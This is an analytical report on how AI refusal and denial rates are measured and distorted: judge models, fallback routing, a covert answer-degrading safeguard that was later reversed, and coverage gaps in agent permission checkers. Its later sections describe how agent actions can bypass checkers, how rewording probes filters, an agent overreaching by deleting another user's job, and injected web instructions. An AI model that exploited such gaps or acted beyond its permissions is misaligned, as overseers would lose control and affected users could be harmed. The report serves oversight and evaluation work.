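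The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its decisions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models the same 880 items under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. It also repeated each instruction unchanged, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the effect was about three times as large for ratings from one to five as for the next most affected task. The tasks concerned factual accuracy and text quality, so the size of the effect on refusal labels is unknown. A tester who replaces "refused or not" with a five-level scale should still check that the judge can use the scale consistently.

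### Panels and human readers

A panel combines the labels of several judges. Weidener and colleagues used three models as judges, none from a company whose models they were judging. Each judge gave every reply one of five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive. The reply received the label that at least two judges chose, or the most restrictive of the three labels if all the judges disagreed.

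The three judges each chose a different label for 257 of 12,684 replies, or 2.0%. Weidener and colleagues report that 256 of these ended up with one of the three labels for refusing or not responding, and conclude that the judges differed only about the type of refusal. But the tie rule makes that result almost inevitable. Only two of the five labels are for help, so three different labels must include at least one for refusing or not responding, and the rule selects it. If one judge chose full help, another partial help and the third "direct refusal", the reply would be labelled a direct refusal. The rule can only raise the overall rate, by at most two percentage points.

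Adding judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judge models with 6,642 human labels (the paper also gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches add up to the higher figure). These judges decide whether a reply is harmful, not whether it is a refusal. On some types of request they agreed with one another almost every time and were still wrong. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

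Researchers usually measure the other methods against human labels, but people also need a definition and sometimes apply it badly. Zahraei and colleagues' reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but they were answering a narrow question, whether the text contained an answer. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had a harder task. They rated replies from one (an explicit refusal) to five (full compliance), and the researchers treated three and above as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply wouldn't have worked. Hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

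Human labelling is also too slow and expensive for people to read all 218,901 replies three times. Instead, they label a sample, and researchers use it to estimate how often the automatic judge is wrong.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

Judges rarely disagree that "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a refusal. They disagree more often about replies that partly help, change the subject or contain nothing useful. RefusalBench shows how much the refusal rate depends on whether these replies are counted as refusals. All four rates below come from the same labelled replies.

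| Labels counted as refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 29.1% |
| Direct and indirect refusals | 30.2% |
| Direct and indirect refusals, non-responsive replies | 31.5% |
| All of these and partial compliance | 47.3% |

Partial help with a warning accounts for most of the difference. Weidener and colleagues found a "hedge but help" pattern on the dual-use prompts in nine of 18 leading models. A yes-or-no label hides this pattern and doesn't distinguish a reply that leaves out one dangerous step from one that gives everything and adds a warning.

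**Evasive replies** answer a narrower or safer question than the one the user asked. They made up only 1.1% of the RefusalBench replies, but the paper treats them inconsistently. Its methods section defines the main refusal rate as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, while its results section uses direct plus indirect refusals. The two definitions give similar overall rates, 30.4% and 30.2%, but can differ more for individual models. This is probably why the paper reports the lowest rate of any model as both 0.1% and 0.6%.

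Small models often give off-topic replies or echo the prompt when they can't understand it. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as a refusal if it was irrelevant or only repeated the request. When they tested the judge on 1,500 disguised prompts with no reply attached, it labelled every one a refusal. In a sample of the study's replies labelled as refusals, the two checking models classed 63% and 49% as echoes or irrelevant. An echo is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model detected any danger. The researchers therefore recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and rejected any result that moved by more than its margin of error. The main comparison of four models passed this check.

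Empty replies can result from a filter, a lost connection or a length limit. RefusalBench's phrase-matching program labelled them all refusals, while its panel could label those not caused by a filter "non-responsive". An empty reply has no text to show its cause, so the tester needs the technical record to choose the right label.

**A judge model may itself refuse** to label a reply. One of the models that checked Zhang and colleagues' labels refused to label 27 of the 200 replies, including 20% of the replies to harmful prompts and 8% of the replies to harmless ones. The researchers left these out. Bellibatlu and colleagues record a judge's refusals separately from output that their program can't read. If a program instead counts both as "no" or "yes", the judge's refusals affect the tested model's refusal rate. A tester can show how much by calculating the rate twice, counting every missing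 verdict first as a refusal and then as a non-refusal. With 27 of 200 verdicts missing, the two rates would differ by 13.5 percentage points.

### Whether faulty tests tend to look safe

Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects they found in their own testing or in common practice, and argue that such defects tend to make models look safer than they are.

| | Defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test covered only disguised prompts, with no plain-text rate for comparison | Looks safer |
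| 2 | Attack tests left out harmless prompts | Looks safer |
| 3 | The judge of successful attacks counted almost any non-refusal as a success | Looks less safe |
| 4 | The refusal judge counted echoes as refusals | Looks safer |
| 5 | Harmful prompts were longer, so length alone partly separated them from harmless ones | Distorts readings of the model's internal activity |
| 6 | A reading of internal activity could be statistically significant without showing that the model understood the text | Distorts readings of internal activity |
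| 7 | The program recorded "not measured" as "no" | Looks safer |
| 8 | A strict matching rule marked 328 good restatements of disguised prompts as failures | Looks safer |
| 9 | Researchers tested a detector of internal activity on the same items they had used to build it | Overstates what the detector can do |
| 10 | A required check for echoes never ran on one set of results | Looks safer |
| 11 | Nobody checked whether models understood the disguised harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones | Leaves a gap in the evidence |
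| 12 | The program kept individual verdicts for only one of three conditions | Makes margins of error too wide |

Of the seven defects that affect apparent safety, six make the model look safer. Zhang and colleagues think this is no coincidence, because a broken test usually shows no successful attacks, and people don't look for bugs when the result is reassuring. This is plausible, since a garbled prompt or a reply dropped by a program usually leads to no harmful output.

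However, the list is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes mainly from one team's work on one kind of test. If each of the seven defects had been equally likely to point either way, at least six would have pointed towards safety about one time in sixteen. The defects also aren't independent, since the tenth is a failure to check for the fourth. The first two leave out the comparison a reader needs to interpret a count, but they don't make the count itself wrong.

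*A Coin Flip for Safety* found many errors in the opposite direction. An automatic judge had flagged all 6,642 replies in the study as harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them harmless. The problem grows with the number of attempts. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any one of the replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 harmless replies will be counted as a successful attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false flags.

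That study could hardly have found the opposite error, harmful replies judged safe, because people labelled only replies that the first judge had flagged. This selection also removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge, so the four judges' near-chance accuracy is weak evidence of how they perform on ordinary traffic. The paper cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with that weakness could mistake a harmful reply for a safe one if it opens with an apology.

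The two sets of findings are consistent once we account for useless replies. A judge that has to decide whether the model refused tends to count a useless reply as a refusal, which makes the model look safe, while a judge that has to decide whether an attack succeeded can count the same reply as a success, which makes the model look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues had both problems. Their refusal judge labelled every bare echo a refusal, and their attack judge reported successful attacks in 61% to 70% of replies to harmless prompts that contained no attack.

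The effect of mislabelling an answer as a refusal also depends on the prompts. FANAR's misread answers made it look overcautious because the survey questions were legitimate, but the same mistakes on harmful prompts would have made it look safe. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that testers look less hard for errors in results they welcome, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that any particular reported refusal rate is too high.

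### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the overall rate. Two figures describe the judge:

sensitivity = real refusals labelled as refusals ÷ all real refusals

specificity = other replies labelled as non-refusals ÷ all other replies

The observed refusal rate combines the real refusals that the judge caught with the other replies that it mislabelled:

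observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for disease screening in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 80% of replies as refusals, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 70%. The true refusal rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.50 ÷ 0.68, which is about 74%. At that rate, the judge would correctly label about 72% of all replies as refusals and wrongly label another 8%, which adds up to the observed 80%.

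The denominator is Youden's J for the judge. When a judge's labels are close to random guesses, J is close to zero and the correction becomes useless. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. The correction therefore won't work for judges as poor as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Even a good judge needs to be checked on a large enough sample of replies. If the 70% specificity came from 50 replies, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%, and the corrected rate could be from 67% to 77%. That range doesn't include uncertainty about the sensitivity or the observed rate.

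The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the check and in the real test. FANAR shows how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose a judge labels 80% of replies as refusals for each of two models, but its specificity is 95% for the model that writes short replies and 70% for the one that rambles. If its sensitivity is 98% for both, the true refusal rates are about 81% and 74%. Correcting both models with the same average error rates would hide this difference. The judge's error rates can also differ between harmful and harmless prompts, so correcting a harm gap requires separate error rates for each. A corrected rate below zero or above 100% is often a sign that the error rates came from a different kind of reply.

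The human check also has to include replies that the judge labelled as non-refusals. Zahraei and colleagues' reviewers checked only the replies labelled as refusals. They found that 72.8% were genuine, which is the judge's precision, but couldn't tell how many refusals the judge had missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation. It corrects the reported success rate by multiplying it by precision, which removes false alarms but can't add missed cases.

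The formula estimates the rate that the human labellers would have reported, but no correction can determine what should count as a refusal. If the labellers' instructions counted echoes as refusals, the corrected rate includes them too.

### Training models to give safe partial answers

Some developers now train models to give partial answers, which makes these answers harder to treat as an occasional nuisance. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this with two differently worded requests for the same information about igniting fireworks from a distance. An older model, o3, gave full technical details when the request read like an engineering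 problem and refused when the wording was more suspicious.

GPT-5's safety training began with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a safe completion that gives general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model received a score for each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both parts of the reward, helpfulness and safety, run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests something useful can earn more than 0.1, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help.

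OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The test is now whether the reply would make the harm materially easier to carry out, rather than whether the user seems to want advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model may describe common car theft methods in broad terms. It should still refuse if a user says they want to blow up a building, even if the information itself would normally be allowed.

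Yuan and colleagues tested the result on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A model graded each reply for safety and graded the safe replies for helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal got the lowest mark. The reasoning version of GPT-5 beat o3 on safety by nine percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and ten on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so better evidence comes from two versions of a smaller model that the researchers trained to differ only in their safety training. Safe-completion training improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. It also raised the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts by more than a point.

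Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. GPT-5's unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A refusal count is a poor way to measure this kind of improvement. OpenAI's announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, includes GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question. The reply opens with "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions", then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. Matching it against a phrase list would label it a refusal. A panel using RefusalBench's five labels could reasonably choose direct refusal, indirect refusal or partial compliance.

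How the judge labels partial answers can reverse a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose an old version receives 100 malicious prompts, refuses 90 and gives harmful help on 10. Its replacement refuses 50, gives safe partial answers to 45 and gives harmful help on 5. If the judge counts only outright refusals, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 50%. If it also counts partial answers as refusals, the rate rises from 90% to 95%. The number of harmful replies falls from 10 to 5 either way.

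Counting harmful replies directly avoids this problem, and Anthropic's harmless response rate for Fable 5.1 comes close to doing so. But the judge then has to decide whether a partial answer is dangerous. That is usually harder than recognising a refusal, and in biology or computer security it may take an expert.

Research since the GPT-5 work has not settled on replacing refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives, but under its own method the model still refuses the same requests, adding an explanation and constructive suggestions to the refusal. If the method works as intended, replies should become more useful while the refusal count stays about the same. Safe completions can produce equally useful replies and also lower the count.

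## How retries, fallbacks and hidden interventions change the count

The service labels each block, so no judge is needed to identify them. But the total depends on whether the service and the customer's program then give up, try again or pass the request to another model. The same blocked question can add nothing to a refusal count, or add five. Anthropic documents these steps in detail for its API, which other companies' programs use to access its models.

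### What happens to a blocked request

When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 before the model has written anything, Anthropic returns status code 200. Web services use codes in the 200s for success and codes in the 400s and 500s for errors. The "refusal" label appears only inside the response, so a company that monitors its software by counting errors would record none even if the classifier had blocked every request. Customers who send requests in bulk get the result "succeeded" for a blocked item, also with "refusal" inside it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to track refusals as a separate signal.

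As of late 2026, the field that names the policy area has five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The field can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value. The counts in a report that lists refusals by category can therefore add up to less than the total number of refusals.

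By default, the program receives the refusal and nothing more happens. If a customer turns on fallback, Anthropic's service instead sends the request to a second model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and returns that model's answer. The response then has the ordinary stop reason for a finished answer, so a count of responses marked "refusal" misses the block. The block can still be traced, because the response names the second model as the one that answered, a marker shows where and why it took over, and a usage record lists both attempts.

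Customers can name up to three fallback models, which the service tries in order. If the original model and three fallbacks all refuse, the program receives only one refusal.

Fallback also changes the mix of refusals that remain. If a customer lets Anthropic choose the fallback model, another model normally answers a flagged cybersecurity question, but a flagged attempt to extract the model's reasoning stays a refusal because it has no recommended fallback. After turning fallback on, a customer might wrongly conclude that users had shifted from hacking to reasoning extraction.

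LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median refusal of this kind came after the model had run four commands. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. A long task may involve dozens of requests, so a block on the last one barely changes the refusal rate per request, even though the user may lose the whole task.

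Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service reported blocks differently. According to its 2025 documentation, a program received an error with code 400 if the filter stopped the prompt, but a success code if it stopped the answer, with "content_filter" given as the reason the output ended. Error monitoring would have caught blocked prompts on Azure but missed blocked answers, while on Anthropic's service it misses both. A company that used both services and counted only errors could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's filters never blocked anything. Azure also let requests through unfiltered when the filter was down or too slow, and noted the failure in the response. An outage could therefore lower the number of blocks, which a reader might mistake for better behaviour by users.

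### One conversation, several totals

After a fallback, Anthropic's service sends later turns in the conversation straight to the model that answered. This saves the customer from paying for another attempt that the classifier would predictably block. Those later turns have no fallback marker, because no model declined them. The routing lasts about an hour but isn't guaranteed, so a program has to handle a return to the original model at any time.

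Suppose the classifier blocks the first turn of a ten-turn conversation, and the routing then stays in place so that a fallback model answers all ten turns. No response is marked "refusal", one has a fallback marker, and all ten come from a model the customer did not request. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show different arrangements.

| After the first block | Responses marked "refusal" | Fallback markers | Turns another model answered | Conversations affected |
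|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service falls back and keeps later turns on the fallback model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| The service tries Fable 5 first on every turn, and the classifier blocks it every time | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The customer's own code sends the request to another model and stays there | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| The customer has no fallback, and the program sends the same request five times in all | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

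The classifier has the same rules in all four rows. For the first row, a publisher dividing by ten turns could accurately report a refusal rate of 0%, a fallback rate of 10% or a 100% share of turns answered by another model. The number of blocks shows how often the filter acted, but a customer who paid for Fable 5 will care more about the ten turns that another model answered.

A developer who replaces some retry code with Anthropic's built-in fallback moves from the third row to the first. This is an ordinary engineering improvement, but it cuts the number of responses marked "refusal" from one per affected conversation to zero. On a chart, this would look as if the filter had suddenly become much more permissive.

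The five refusals in the last row come from the common programming practice of resending any request that fails. Resending works for a brief network fault but rarely for a block, because the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation. Users can cause the same repetition by hand. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model after a switch, but changing back to Fable 5 may trigger another fallback if the original request is still there.

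A shortage of capacity can increase the count too. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the service skips the second attempt and returns the original refusal. Suppose the classifier flags 100 requests in an hour, and the fallback model would accept them all but has room for only 80. The customer gets 20 refusals, but would get none with spare capacity. Anthropic adds the name of a model to retry when it has skipped the attempt. Analysts can use that field to separate most of these cases from other refusals, but they can't do so from the stop reason alone.

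Changes in recording can have the same effect. Bricken and colleagues told developers in their June 2026 guide that if a streamed response (one that arrives piece by piece) was blocked before any output, the stream would begin with the fallback model's answer and contain no fallback event. Anthropic's later documentation describes a marker at the start of the answer in that case. A developer who counted markers across both periods would see the count rise even if users and classifiers had stayed the same.

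Bills are no better a substitute for a log. In June, Anthropic did not charge for the input when a block came before any output. By September it was charging for such blocks in three categories: biology, building competing models and reasoning extraction. It said charging would disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it chose categories where it measured few false denials. A count of billed refusals would have jumped when the policy changed, and would still leave out most cybersecurity blocks.

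Bricken and colleagues recommend using the usage record to tell reliably which model served a turn, since it covers turns that went straight to the fallback model. Anthropic also suggests logging one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, with an alert if the two totals diverge. The alert should reveal parts of a program where a developer forgot to set up fallback. But the ten-turn conversation produces one block and ten fallback answers even when everything works as intended, so the alert needs to leave out turns that the service routed directly to the fallback model.

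Some changes in the count reflect a change in what the filter permits, as when Fable 5's biology blocks fell in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained it on new examples, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. To tell a change like this from a change in routing, a customer could send the same set of requests before and after the change, with fallback turned off and one attempt at each.

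### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A careful developer could find all the blocks described so far in the responses, but for about a day in June 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that left developers no sign of its use.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June. In the launch announcement, it described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on a model's output to copy its abilities). It promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers caused a fallback. Anthropic did not mention another safeguard in the announcement, but disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

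Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It concerned requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less effective. According to the passage, this safeguard, unlike the others, would "not be visible to the user".

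The card gave three examples of how this could work. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers the service adds to the model's internal activity as it writes, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of additional weights, which a service can apply to selected requests. None of these methods requires the model to decline anything. Anthropic's revised card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, so the effects could be large, at least in development.

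This kind of intervention does not appear in any column of the table above. Fable 5 itself answers the request, so there is no refusal to count, no fallback marker and no turn that another model answered. A judge reading the reply would label it an attempt to help.

Users might have noticed that an answer was poor, but models give poor answers for many reasons. To establish whether the safeguard was the cause, an outsider would have needed to run the same AI-development tasks on the model with and without it, and the public had no access to a version without it.

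Anthropic, which could measure the safeguard from its own side, estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because of that concentration, the effect on those organisations could be considerable. If they accounted for 0.1% of traffic and nearly all of the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. Companies that build AI models probably send far more requests than the average customer, so the true share is probably smaller. Neither estimate would have helped such a company identify which of its answers to distrust.

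#### The criticism and Anthropic's reasons

Researchers and policy specialists objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Some objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. Understanding AI reported a more practical worry, that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or use it for public-interest AI research.

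Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the policy would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic maintained that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

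Anthropic's reasons for restricting these requests are separate from its reasons for hiding the restriction. According to the system card, the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written rule would not stop the developers most willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

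*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which would let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

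This argument has some merit, because a person who gets a notice after every block can keep rewording a request until the notices stop. Without that feedback, it is harder to work out what the filter catches. But complaints from people whose work a filter has wrongly stopped are one of the main ways to discover false positives, and when the safeguard is hidden, those people don't know that anything has happened. The claim of very few false positives therefore rested entirely on Anthropic's own measurements, and the design prevented complaints that might have contradicted it.

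#### The change to visible fallback

Late on 10 June, Anthropic reversed the decision and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog.

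Anthropic kept the restriction, so the reversal addressed the complaints about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison welcomed the new visibility but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, companies publish specifications of how they have trained their models to behave, but Fable 5 showed that a company can change that behaviour after training, while the model is running. Forethought argues that guarantees about that stage should be taken as seriously as the specifications.

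The reversal also changed refusal counts. On 9 June, a flagged request about training infrastructure added nothing to a customer's count. After the reversal, the same request produced a refusal or a fallback marker, and Anthropic's documentation now includes a category for it that was missing from the launch-day guide. A customer's log would have shown these denials rising from zero, although Anthropic had been interfering with such requests since the launch.

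Additional interventions could still have caused part of any rise in denials. Anthropic had said in its statement that visible safeguards were harder to aim narrowly, and it warned that users might experience more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Customers had no record of the earlier interventions, so they couldn't tell how many of the new denials were additional and how many had only become visible. They also now received ordinary answers from a less capable model instead of weakened answers from Fable 5, and a refusal count doesn't measure which were more useful.

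### How benchmarks treat a fallback answer

When testers put a question to Fable 5 and Opus answers it, they can accept the answer, mark the task as failed or leave the task out. This choice can greatly change the score.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three results. The company, which runs independent tests of AI models, used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It published scores that accept fallback answers and scores that count any task a fallback model helped with as a failure. The last row of the table is calculated from its figures. On SRE Bench, for example, the score with fallback answers accepted was 22.90% of 262 tasks, or 60 successes. Counting assisted tasks as failures lowered it to 10.69%, or 28 successes. Fallback models assisted on 195 tasks, so Fable 5.1 handled 67 alone and succeeded on 28 of those, or 41.8%.

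| Treatment of tasks with a fallback | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Count as a failure | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Leave out | 41.8% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench the highest figure is almost four times the lowest, and all three come from the same run. The differences are much smaller on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because only 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback. The 41.8% figure is the least suitable for ranking Fable 5.1 against other models, since it covers only the quarter of the tasks in which its classifiers did not intervene. Those tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

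Accepting fallback answers makes sense for a buyer who plans to use fallback, because the score describes what the buyer will get. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 this way at its launch, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and ranked it first on its index of model intelligence. Fable 5's scores in Anthropic's system card also include answers from Opus 4.8. Counting fallback answers as failures suits a buyer without fallback, who would receive no answer. Neither score isolates the underlying model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks that the classifiers stopped it from completing.

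Leaving out blocked tasks can change which model scores higher. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI programming agents, compared Fable 5 with a cheaper Opus model on 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 led by 92.9 points to 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 other tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those 26 as zeros would lower Fable 5's average to about 90.3. Opus would then score higher if it averaged more than about 32 points on them, which it probably would have done easily. Readers can do this calculation only because Tessl disclosed the exclusion.

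Testers face the same choice in safety tests, where it directly changes the refusal rate. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts to a service and the classifier blocks all of them. The fallback model then refuses 60, gives safe partial answers to 30 and gives harmful help on 10. The refusal rate is 100% if the tester counts every fallback as a refusal, but 60% if the tester reads only the final replies. A buyer who turns fallback on will be exposed to the 10 harmful answers, which the 100% figure leaves out and the 60% figure doesn't separate from the 30 safe ones.

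## What a denial log for AI agents records and what it misses

The counts so far cover requests to a model and its replies. When an AI agent acts on other systems, its denial log includes an action only if a checker examined it, rejected it and recorded the rejection. The log therefore misses the many actions that no checker examines, as well as many rejections that are never recorded.

### From a proposed action to a log entry

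An agent acts by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a tool, such as a command line or a customer database, and specifies what it should do. A surrounding program has to read the call and run the tool for the model, so developers can add a check before the tool runs.

Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. With a permission system like Claude Code's auto mode in place, this is what happens:

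1. The model proposes the deletion as a tool call.
2. The permission system compares the call with its fixed rules. If no rule settles the matter, a classifier decides.
3. The program runs the call or rejects it. A rejection comes with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
4. The program writes a log entry, if its recording policy calls for one.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs so that hostile text on a web page can't reach it. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number found in a listing from one the agent made up.

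Auto mode's limit of three denials in a row or twenty in a session also caps how many denials can reach the log. When an unattended run hits the limit, auto mode ends the process because no human can take over. An agent that would have tried a forbidden action 500 times in such a run therefore leaves at most twenty classifier denials.

Companies that build their own agents can put the check in a gateway, a separate service that tool calls pass through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that runs outside the agent's code, intercepts and evaluates every action sent through it, and logs each decision. If an agent has another route to the same tool, it can act without the gateway recording anything.

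### Deny rate and coverage

The usual summary of such a log is the deny rate:

deny rate = rejected actions ÷ evaluated actions

The denominator leaves out every action that nobody checked. Coverage measures how much that matters:

coverage = evaluated actions ÷ all relevant actions

Someone has to decide which actions are relevant. A reasonable choice is every action that changes something, sends data out or reads something confidential. The number of denials in the log is then:

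logged denials = relevant actions × coverage × deny rate × share of denials recorded

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 relevant actions in a month, of which 200 are dangerous. The checker rejects 90% of the dangerous actions it evaluates and 1% of the harmless ones. The next month, a software change makes half the actions bypass the checker, and everything else stays the same.

| | Every call checked | A random half bypasses the checker | The bypassing half includes every dangerous call |
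|---|---|---|---|
| Actions evaluated | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous actions rejected | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 98 | 49 | 50 |
| Denials in the log | 278 | 139 | 50 |
| Deny rate | 2.78% | 2.78% | 1.00% |
| Dangerous actions that ran | 20 | 110 | 200 |

If calls bypass the checker at random, the log shrinks by half but the deny rate stays at 2.78%, so the rate alone would not reveal the change. If the dangerous calls all bypass it, the deny rate also falls, and a manager might conclude that the agent is behaving better. This second case is a realistic worry because new and powerful tools are often not yet connected to the checker.

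OWASP CRS, a set of rules for firewalls that filter traffic to websites, has a setting that deliberately lets some requests skip the rules at random. At 50%, according to OWASP CRS's *Sampling Mode*, each request has an even chance of skipping the rules and getting an ordinary response. The firewall logs a warning each time this happens, so a careless count of warnings could include requests that the rules never examined.

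Even with full coverage, a deny rate has several possible explanations.

| Deny rate | Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safe agent | The agent rarely proposes anything harmful |
| Low | Loose rules | An administrator has allowed every command in a scripting language |
| Low | Missing coverage | Risky calls go through a tool that the checker doesn't examine |
| Low | Broken logging | The checker rejects calls, but the entries never reach the log |
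| High | Real attack | Instructions hidden in web pages keep pushing the agent to send out data |
| High | Malformed calls | The agent leaves out a required field and tries again |
| High | Strict rules | The system rejects anything that nobody has expressly permitted |

Strict rules can produce a high denial rate without any misbehaviour. AWS's rules for agents automatically deny any call that matches no policy. If a company connected a new tool before writing a policy for it, the system would reject every call to that tool, however harmless.

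A deny rate can also fall because people change the rules to allow actions that were previously denied. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a tool that reads logged denials and generates rules to allow the same actions. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* warns administrators not to try this tool first, because a wrongly labelled file is a more common cause of denials. If an administrator ran it on every denial, the log would show very few new denials, but the system would be much less protected.

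### Error rates and coverage in Claude Code

Anthropic has published the auto mode classifier's rates of false denials and false allows, which are much more informative than a deny rate. It measured false denials on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and false allows on the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier and on 1,000 invented attempts to send out confidential data. The table gives the rates for the quick first stage, which errs towards blocking, and for both stages together.

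| | False denials, real traffic | False allows, real overreach | False allows, invented data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

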